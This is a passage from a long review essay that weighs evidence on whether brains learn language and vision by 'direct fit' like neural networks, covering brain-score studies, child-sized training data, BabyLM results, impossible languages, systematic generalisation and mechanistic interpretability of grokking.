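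The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, in which none of 146 comparisons passed all four required tests. The language model's embeddings had to beat controls such as random numbers and time-shifted versions of themselves, and they had to reproduce the patterns that brains share with each other. Removing one kind of information had to harm the corresponding predictions in particular. Finally, the scores had to come close to the agreement between brains.

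This result is weaker evidence against language models than it seems. Only 35 of Jia's 414 prediction scores were above zero even before the comparison with controls, so the analysis found little match. The data included the podcast recordings in which Goldstein and colleagues had found clear matches. When Jia compared the podcast listeners' brains with each other, they also failed the test of shared patterns, although repeated recordings in another data set passed it. A language model's failure on the podcast data is therefore weak evidence that it differs from human brains.

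### Two clocks

Even a model that scored perfectly on a perfect measure might not explain how the brain works. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock predicts exactly what a mechanical clock will show but has no gears, so studying its insides would not reveal how the mechanical clock works. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* to a study in which AI models wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that took people longer.

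The risk is greater for language than for vision. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that researchers knew the order of the visual areas before comparing them with a network's layers. They know much less about the stages by which the brain processes language, so they have no agreed standard for a successful match.

Hasson and colleagues would not accept that an explanation must reveal a few simple mechanisms. In their "glass box" reply, they argue that a network's architecture, learning rule and objective are enough to explain it. The clocks are a problem even by this standard, because one predicts the other although their architectures differ.

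Brain scores have turned out to be a poor guide to the brain's architecture, learning rule and objective. Several quite different architectures scored about equally well on the recordings that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. Antonello and Huth showed that good scores don't reveal the brain's objective. Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned by backpropagation, so their scores cannot show whether the brain uses a different learning rule.

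The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* proposes that neuroscientists experiment on neural networks by altering them and seeing what changes, as biologists do with laboratory animals. Such experiments would reveal more about causes than another ranking of ready-made models, and Doerig and colleagues also favour them.

### Which claims survive

Given the objection about simple features, Schrimpf and colleagues' recordings no longer support the claims that the brain's objective is to predict the next word or that an untrained transformer already resembles the brain. The narrower claim that adult brains represent words in a graded, context-dependent way is better supported. It rests on the podcast and conversation studies, which held out continuous stretches of data and which the critics did not reanalyze.

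The controlled tests in vision are strong evidence against the claim that current networks see as people do, but fitted networks can still recognise objects and predict a good part of the visual brain's response to ordinary images. Doubts about noise ceilings and rankings affect claims about how closely networks match the brain, and which model is best, more than the claim that a match exists. For example, Goldstein and colleagues predicted responses to left-out words better than chance, and that result doesn't depend on a noise ceiling.

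The clock objection leaves open whether the brain learns by fitting. To settle that, researchers need evidence about learning itself, such as what a network can learn from the amount of language a child hears.

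## Whether a child receives enough data, 2015 to 2026

Direct fit requires dense and varied experience. If children learn to speak by fitting, a few years of ordinary talk must supply enough examples. Researchers can test this by training a network on about as much language as a child gets.

### How many words a child hears

Hasson and colleagues estimated that a child hears several million words a year. They cited Deb Roy and colleagues (2015), who had recorded most of the speech in one child's home. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, collected other estimates. One is 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. Another is about 20 million by that age, and a third ranges from 9 to 110 million. The round figure of 100 million is therefore near the top of these estimates.

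GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elton's ratio of 3,000 between its training text and a child's input fits the high figure:

300 billion ÷ 100 million = 3,000

A language model trained on 300 billion words receives 15,000 times as many as a child who hears 20 million by the age of ten. Companies now train models on trillions of words. Xie and Alanwar report that a person takes in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of what a large language model gets.

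Because of this gap, GPT-3's fluency can't show that a child hears enough to learn language by fitting. But the gap doesn't prove that fitting needs 300 billion words, because GPT-3 was not designed to learn from as little text as possible, and much of its training text contained facts, foreign languages and computer code that toddlers don't know.

Raw counts also give every word equal weight. In *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, speech directed to children predicted their own speech better than overheard speech did. For one-year-olds, overheard speech predicted very little. The useful part of a child's input may therefore be smaller than the count suggests.

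Unlike text-only models, children see what people are talking about, act on it and get answers. These advantages most obviously help them learn what words mean. It is less clear how looking at a boy would teach a child that, in a question, "may" moves in front of the whole phrase that names him. Children born blind also learn grammar, so sight cannot be essential for it.

### Networks trained on a child's share of text

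In the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may use their own text or a standard collection. In 2025 the 100-million-word collection contained 29 million words from recordings of adults talking with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation.

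The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best results:

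| | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Adults | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. It learns by predicting the next word, as GPT-2 does, and by filling in hidden words using the words on either side. Part of its advantage comes from this second kind of training, which is unrealistic because people cannot use words they haven't heard yet.

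Early entrants could also train on their text as many times as they liked. The organisers at first defended this by arguing that people can learn from their memories of what they hear. By 2025 they had decided that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were implausible for a child, and they limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Under this rule, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT on the language tasks. The best new entry averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. Many teams tried to imitate parents by presenting simple text before complex text, but changes to the network's design or objective function worked better.

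A model by Yang, Zhu and colleagues led the public ranking for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, according to their paper *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). An AI research system had developed the model largely by itself. The ten models the paper compares scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, well below GPT-BERT's 81% in 2024. Changes to the tests may account for some of the drop, but the drop suggests that rereading had contributed a good deal to GPT-BERT's score. In the 100-million-word track, the best BLiMP score by May 2026 was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

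Wilcox (2025), writing for the organisers of the first challenge, concludes that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The BLiMP scores support this for common constructions, but other abilities lag behind. Charpentier and colleagues tested models on the past tenses of made-up verbs, where people might turn "veed" into "ved", "veeded" or "vode". The models' preferences became more like people's only after the models had read somewhere between 10 and 50 million words. The same report describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

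Bazin and colleagues write that networks learn grammar about equally well from Wikipedia and from transcripts of talk with children. They take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently, because children are surrounded by speech and some studies find that speech addressed to them matters. But nobody knows whether a child raised on encyclopedia articles read aloud would learn grammar any worse, because this has never been tried.

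### Brain recordings and 100 million words

If a network needs far more text than a child before its embeddings predict brain activity, it is a poor model of how the brain came to represent language. Hosseini and colleagues trained four copies of a small GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from books and Wikipedia, then used each copy to predict the fMRI responses of people reading short passages. The copy trained on 100 million words predicted them about as well as a fully trained GPT-2, while the two copies trained on less text did significantly worse.

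However, that copy had gone through its text more than ten times and processed about 1.9 billion tokens in all. In a second experiment, the researchers trained one model on a collection of 9 billion tokens, so nearly all the text it processed early in training was new, as most sentences are to a child. After 105 million tokens, it still predicted brain responses significantly less well than at the end of training. Its predictions stopped improving at about 1 billion tokens, roughly ten times what a child hears by the age of ten.

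Hosseini and colleagues also used the same procedure and passage recordings as Schrimpf and colleagues, so Hadidi and colleagues' objection about simple features applies here. A network may learn features such as sentence length early in training and improve little at matching the recordings after that. The study shows that a network can match these recordings without training on billions of words, but it gives little evidence about whether 100 million words are enough to learn a language.

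### Learning from a camera on a child's head

For vision and word meanings, researchers can train a network on something close to what a child saw. In the SAYCam project, three infants wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week from roughly six to 32 months of age, producing 478 hours of video.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of these children, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. The network turned each video frame into one embedding and the words spoken at that moment into another. Training moved the two closer together and pushed the embeddings of mismatched frames and words apart. In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.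 The network was right 62% of the time on frames from the child's own recordings and 35% of the time on pictures of objects the child had never seen.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained standard networks on up to 200 hours of video from one child, with no accompanying words. On tests such as recognising object categories, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

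These networks had far less experience than a two-year-old, so their scores don't show the limit of what can be learned by fitting a childhood's worth of data. But they also avoided much of the difficulty a child faces. People often talk about things that a child isn't looking at. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) analysed 325 hours of speech from 19 children's families and found that clear matches between what a child hears and sees are much rarer than in the data AI companies use. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used another program, which a child doesn't have, to keep only the SAYCam clips in which the words fitted the picture, and this left 138 of the 478 hours.

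The largest collection of this kind is BabyView. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 868 hours of it, about three months of waking life, recorded from 34 children. Each training example was a pair of frames less than half a second apart. The network was given the whole first frame but only a tenth of the second, and had to fill in the rest. To do this well, it had to use the first frame to determine what things looked like and the few visible patches of the second to determine how they had moved.

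The researchers could then use the network for other tasks without further training. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shifted one small patch of the cup in the input and checked which other parts of the predicted picture moved with it. The network chose the nearer of two points over 90% of the time and found objects about as well as some programs trained on labelled pictures. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

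It also scored close to 100% on most tests of simple physics, such as predicting what happens when a hand pulls away a supporting object. But the researchers used a lenient standard, counting a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. They did not test whether the network predicts that a hidden object still exists. They compared the network with other AI systems and not with children, because they assumed people would make almost no mistakes.

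Another recent design, V-JEPA2, passed nearly all the physics tests after training on a larger and more varied set of videos, but not after training on BabyView. Whether a given amount of experience is enough therefore depends on the learner's design. Aw, Kotar and colleagues distinguish innate machinery for learning from innate knowledge of the world. Their network started with a well-chosen task and architecture but no concept of an object. Hasson's group accepts this kind of inborn learning machinery.

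### Faces before experience

A more direct way to look for inborn knowledge is to withhold the experience. Monkeys, like people, have patches of visual cortex that respond mainly to faces. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised macaques without letting them see faces, by having their human carers wear masks (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, 2017). These monkeys did not develop face patches, but they did develop patches for other categories, including hands, and their visual cortex had a normal map of the visual field. They also looked at hands more than at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys preferred faces from early on.

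Hasson and colleagues cite this study to support their view that the brain has little need for inborn templates. Arcaro's team proposed that a young monkey looks at whatever matters in its surroundings, and that what it looks at shapes its cortex. The map of the visual field, which is present at birth, would explain why face patches appear in about the same place in every animal.

Yoichi Sugita had reached a different conclusion in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008). His monkeys also saw no faces for the first six months to two years of their lives. When he first showed them photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell individual human and monkey faces apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they could readily tell apart only faces of that species.

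Direct fit accounts well for the second half of Sugita's result, which resembles the other-race effect, but not for the first half, in which monkeys preferred faces before they had seen any. The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things, since a monkey could distinguish faces without having a specialised patch for them. But the animals' looking preferences directly conflict, and both studies involved few monkeys. Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that experience builds the face patches than that nothing about faces is inborn.

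Researchers cannot deprive human infants of faces, so they scan infants' brains as early as possible. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) found brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and scenes in infants aged two to nine months. In 2026 Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues reported scans of more than 100 two-month-olds, whose brain activity already differed between categories of object.

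Such early organisation is evidence against a slow start from random wiring, but the scans are still consistent with rapid learning. A two-month-old who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 480 hours of visual experience, more than half the length of the BabyView recordings that trained Aw and Kotar's network. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that an earlier project with 143 hours of infant video found that young babies' views are full of faces and that hands predominate later.

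### A genome too small for the wiring

Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from inborn wiring and that AI researchers overrate learning. It notes that many animals can do a great deal almost from birth. A foal walks within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt.

The genome cannot list that wiring, however. To name one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, and a human brain has at least 100 trillion connections:

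10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if all of it described the brain, it would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection. Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and that these rules give learning a strong head start. He calls this limit a "genomic bottleneck". It works like regularisation, because the genome can encode only wiring patterns that have a short description.

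Both sides can use the argument from genome size. The genome could not hold even the weights of GPT-2, which take up about 48 billion bits, so a child cannot inherit a finished language network. But an inborn bias towards rules that apply to phrases might need very little room. The size of the genome is therefore evidence against inherited detail, but not against the inherited principles that Chomsky proposed.

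Hasson and colleagues cite Zador themselves. They regard evolution as a fitting process too, so they think the dispute over nature and nurture becomes much less contentious. But if evolution counts as fitting, neither the findings from Sugita's monkeys nor evidence of an inborn grammar could count against their broad claim that blind fitting produced human abilities.

The narrower claim, that a child acquires language and perception by general-purpose fitting, remains testable. An ability that appears before the relevant experience counts against it, and a long record of failure by networks with realistic input and no bias towards language would too. A success counts in its favour only if researchers keep track of where the network's design came from. BabyLM teams reuse the best designs from earlier years and discard the rest, much as evolution does, so a winning network may owe part of its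 success to biases built in by this selection.

### Grammar from child-sized text

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Steven Piantadosi (2023) argued that large models learn to produce fluent grammatical text although nobody built the principles of grammar into them, which linguists in Chomsky's tradition had thought impossible. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) took a milder position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They argued that the models show how much structure a statistical learner can find, and that linguists should use them to study what makes languages learnable.

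Bazin and colleagues object that the BabyLM results don't refute Chomsky's argument. BLiMP mostly tests constructions that occur in almost any text, but his argument concerns constructions that children rarely hear, and the networks do much worse on these.

Questions are the standard case. "The boy who is smiling can swim" has two verbs that could move to the front to form a question. Moving the main one, "can", gives "Can the boy who is smiling swim?", while moving whichever comes first gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Simple questions such as "Can the boy swim?" fit both rules. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from recordings of adults and children talking, and the networks failed to follow the first rule, which depends on how words group into phrases. On PoSH-Bench, a 2026 collection of such cases, GPT-2 trained on 10 million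 words scored 65% overall but barely above chance on questions. Its score on questions was no better after 50 million words, about as many as a five-year-old has heard.

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested knowledge of a rarer kind of sentence. In "Which film did Anna love and Ben hate?", neither verb is followed by an object, and English speakers reject the version that adds one to the second verb, "Which film did Anna love and Ben hate it?" According to Bazin and colleagues, networks trained on the same 9.6 million words could hardly tell such pairs apart. Lan and co-authors argue that children must therefore bring something to language that these networks lack.

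That conclusion is stronger for questions than for the rarer constructions. A child hears 3 to 11 million words a year, so the networks' 9.6 million words equal one to three years of listening, but the judgements they failed to match came from adults. A fairer comparison would be with children who have heard the same number of words.

In another test, a network is trained on examples that fit two rules, to see which one it follows. One rule might depend on whether "the" comes before "a", and the other on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries in the first BabyLM challenge followed the word-order rule, and the winner of the 100-million-word track only weakly favored the grammatical one. This result is more worrying for direct fit than a low score, because a learner that favors the wrong rule may need very many examples to learn the right one.

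Bazin and colleagues don't conclude that grammar is impossible to learn without a language-specific bias. No number of failed networks could prove that, because someone might still design a better learner.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky and two co-authors raised a different objection in a 2023 newspaper essay. They called language models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning that a model would learn real languages and languages no human could acquire with equal ease. If so, the models would explain nothing about why human languages are the way they are.

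In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of a 100-million-word BabyLM collection. They shuffled the words of every sentence in some versions and reversed them in others. In another, the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural appeared a fixed number of words after the verb, so a learner had to count. The models learned ordinary English best. Futrell and Mahowald take this as evidence that models and infants share some preferences.

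The size of the difference varied greatly between versions, and some of it has nothing to do with preference. Ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If the order is random, even a perfect learner needs log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits per sentence to predict it, or about 2.2 bits per word, so it would also find such a language harder than English. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English. Some of these versions rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way. A network can learn such a scheme, but it seems hopeless for a child.

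The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the counting experiment never included a rule based on phrases. The experiment compared a marker several words after the verb with a marker right next to it, and a learner can learn either without understanding phrases. So it doesn't test the preference that Chomsky's questions are about.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final prediction error of 0.83 for English, 1.63 for a version of English in which negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words, and 1.81 for reversed English. Reversal is a good test because a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. But the researchers trained only one model on each language, so chance differences between runs could have affected the figures.

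*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to many languages. The models showed some human-like preferences but did not clearly separate real languages from impossible ones. They could learn an altered version of one language more easily than the natural form of another. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart about equally well. On this evidence, Chomsky and his co-authors overstated their case, because the models do have preferences. But those preferences match human ones too loosely to explain which languages exist.

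Evidence about which languages humans can learn is also limited. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticises Kallini and colleagues for ranking their languages from less to more impossible without a principled scale. It also notes that the direct evidence about people is narrow, and comes from scans in which the brain's language areas become less active when people process impossible rules. It would be unethical to raise a child on reversed English to find out whether the child would learn it.

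## Whether trained networks learn rules or only interpolate, 2018 to 2026

Networks trained on as much language as a child encounters often fail to learn the rules of grammar that linguists look for. Hasson and colleagues argue that a fitted network doesn't need rules, because it interpolates between its training examples. Researchers have since tested whether new cases do fall between the training examples, and whether the network might be using a rule even when they do.

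### Inside the triangle

In the strict sense, interpolation means predicting a case inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation means predicting one outside it. If a program describes every photograph by two numbers, each photograph is a point on a chart, and the convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the training points. With three training photographs, that shape is a triangle.

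Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new cases almost never fall inside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. A point is outside as soon as it is more extreme than every training example in any one direction, and a space with many dimensions has a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 gives the number of examples needed before a new point is likely to fall inside:

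examples needed ≈ 2^(d/2) ÷ d

With 100 dimensions, this comes to about 11 trillion examples, far more than FaceNet's 200 million.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, which are not spread evenly. They took the embeddings of a network trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the 512 numbers, and counted how many test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Networks correctly label many photographs outside the hull, so the researchers concluded that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that predicting new cases in many dimensions requires extrapolation in this sense.

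### What is left of interpolation

Hasson and colleagues may not mean the convex hull, since they write in the preprint of their paper that they use the terms broadly. But a claim made in broad terms is useful only if some result could count against it.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a looser sense of interpolation proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Photographs of a face have many thousands of pixels but differ mainly in a few respects, such as pose and lighting, so they lie on something like a curved sheet within the much larger space of possible images. A network may learn to flatten the sheet and interpolate along it.

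Bonnasse-Gahot tested this idea in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), using small networks that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output to eight, or even four, without losing accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images did lie inside the hull.

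But compression alone can create this result. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for plotting data in two dimensions to the corners of a many-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube lies inside the convex hull of the others, but the plots did not preserve this property.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared test images inside and outside the hull, which was possible because about half fell inside when the compressed space had 16 dimensions. Whether an image was inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network labelled it correctly. Its distance from the nearest training image was a better predictor, both in the compressed space and among the original 128 numbers.

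This makes a version of Hasson and colleagues' claim testable. The network should make more errors the further a new case's embedding is from those of the training examples. Researchers can measure that distance before they check the network's answer, so the claim isn't circular. Bonnasse-Gahot's results support it for small image networks.

However, a network may still be using a rule even if its embeddings of new cases are close to those of old ones, because the network itself produces the embeddings. If it computes the answer by a rule and then gives similar embeddings to cases with the same answer, every new case will be close to old ones.

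A theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos gives interpolation an even broader sense. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that, under this theorem, a trained network's prediction can be rewritten as a comparison between the new input and the training examples. In that sense, every network trained on labelled examples interpolates, including any that has learned a rule, so the theorem can't help decide whether a network has learned a rule or only interpolates.

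### Jump twice

New combinations of familiar words are a harder test. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds need symbols and rules for combining them. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and a system that combines symbols by rule has this ability automatically. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for supporters of networks. Either networks cannot explain the ability and are inadequate as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a system of symbols and so are not an alternative to one.

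Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the objection experimentally. They wrote a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions, then tested the networks on commands left out of training.

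| Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other verbs in every combination | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other verbs in every combination | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks did well with "turn left" because they had produced that action in many contexts, including commands such as "walk left". They had produced the jumping action only for the single word "jump". The network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running. The embedding of "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk" (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), while "jump" scored no higher than 0.15 with any other command.

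Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training set improved accuracy gradually. The best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right with 8 added and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had worked out what "twice" means would not need any of these examples. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes, and one could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

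The review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) concluded that modern neural networks generalise in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way", which is very close to what Hasson and colleagues mean by interpolation. The exact scores depended on the network, since *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks could generalise to some degree.

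SCAN is good evidence that these networks interpolated, but it also makes it harder to believe that people do. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no trouble with a new verb, and later tested this.

### Practice on 100,000 grammars

In the follow-up, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people a made-up language from 14 examples. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means repeating something three times, then "dax fep" means three red circles. Participants answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

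Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each task consisted of study examples and new instructions to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so to do well the network had to work them out from the study examples rather than memorise them.

After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not among the 100,000 used in training. The best of ten trained networks got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it got 82.4% right, close to the human score. The close match is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included human-like errors in the training answers at about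 the human rate.

Similar training almost solved the "jump" test, with an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer trained in the usual way. Both networks used the same standard components, so the ability came mainly from the training. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks cannot combine words systematically. It doesn't resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because test scores can't show whether the network has in effect built a system of symbols. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* extends the result to combinations of colours and animals, and finds that such a network, like people, does better when similar examples come in blocks.

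The trained network still got every item wrong when SCAN commands needed longer outputs than those in training, and when another test used new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the instructions within it are unlike the study examples. So the network can apply a new rule within a task, but it probably interpolates between tasks.

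Hasson and colleagues could accept this, since people meet many kinds of tasks as they grow up. But they would then have to accept that interpolating and following a rule are compatible, and explain where people get enough practice. Lake and Baroni grant that no child learns from thousands of artificial grammars, although they think children may get better at combining words through practice.

### Adding on a circle

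Researchers can examine a network's internal calculations to find out whether it follows a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers start again at 0 after 112, much as hours start again on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

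The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, or 59 for each training pair. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 is closer to 8 than to 90, so at the start it could not copy the answer from a similar-looking pair.

The trained network solved the problem with trigonometry. An ordinary 12-hour clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2, shows the method with simpler numbers:

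1. The network turns each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. It adds the angles by using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, together with the matching identity for sines. The result is the cosine and sine of 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. For each possible answer, it calculates the cosine of the difference between 60° and that answer's angle. The correct answer, 2, scores 1. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
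4. It repeats this with several different angles per number, adds up the scores and chooses the highest.

The last step matters because with a single angle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. One of the five angles in the real network was 14/113 of a full turn per number. With this angle alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five angles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores only 1.4.

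The network learned the trigonometric method without anyone programming trigonometry into it. For the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it memorised them and did badly on the held-out pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually developed the trigonometric method, though its score on held-out pairs hardly changed. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and the score rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking".

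Nanda and colleagues found that the outcome depended on regularisation, here a penalty on large weights. Memorisation and a trigonometric rule can both fit the training pairs perfectly, but the rule can do so with smaller weights. As in the earlier example with two weights, the training method determined which exact fit the network reached, in this case the trigonometric rule.

### Taking the rule away

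Hasson and colleagues can answer such findings with their view that any rule an observer finds in a fitted network is an accident of the data, and that the network doesn't use it. An observer might, after all, describe a network's behaviour by a rule that plays no part in producing it.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the calculation. When they deleted any one of the five angles from the network's output, its error rose sharply. Deleting angles that the method didn't use did no harm, and deleting everything except the five cut the error by 70%. When they removed the five angles' sines and cosines from the network's last hidden layer, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 numbers. The network therefore relied almost entirely on the rule for its correct answers.

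Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, found another sign that networks use such rules. They trained a network to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method, and copied its weights into a larger network, which they then trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network came to use the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

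Hasson and colleagues are partly right that the rule a network learns is an accident. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by either of two methods, known as "Clock" and "Pizza", so the task alone does not determine the rule. But a network can rely on a rule even if it learned that rule by accident.

The addition network also shows why closeness between representations cannot establish whether a network has learned a rule or only interpolates. The pairs (100, 50) and (30, 7) both add up to 37 modulo 113, so the network represents them almost identically by the end of step 2. If only one pair was in the training set, an observer who examined only that stage could correctly say that the network had placed a new case next to an old one. But the pairs are close there because the network has already added the numbers.

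These results come from a very small network and a problem with an exact rule. The network also cannot take numbers above 112 as input, so its rule covers only new pairs of numbers that appeared in its training data.

### Planets without gravity

A network can predict very well without learning the rule that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict a planet's next position from its past ones (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance.

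Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity, which applies to much else besides orbits:

force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun ÷ distance²

Vafa and colleagues gave the network some extra training to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law should learn this easily. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance.

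Part of this test may have been unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when the sun is far heavier, so the training data may have contained little information about the planets' masses. But this would not explain why the network also got the forces wrong along a single planet's orbit.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on records of games usually predicted legal moves. When researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but those boards often allowed the same moves as the real one. The network seemed to keep only the information it needed to predict moves. This fits Hasson and colleagues' view that a network learns whatever its objective rewards.

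In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin with an unrelated symbol. The network never learned precisely which bins were adjacent, so it could not calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity a linear regression could recover from the network's activity.

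| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

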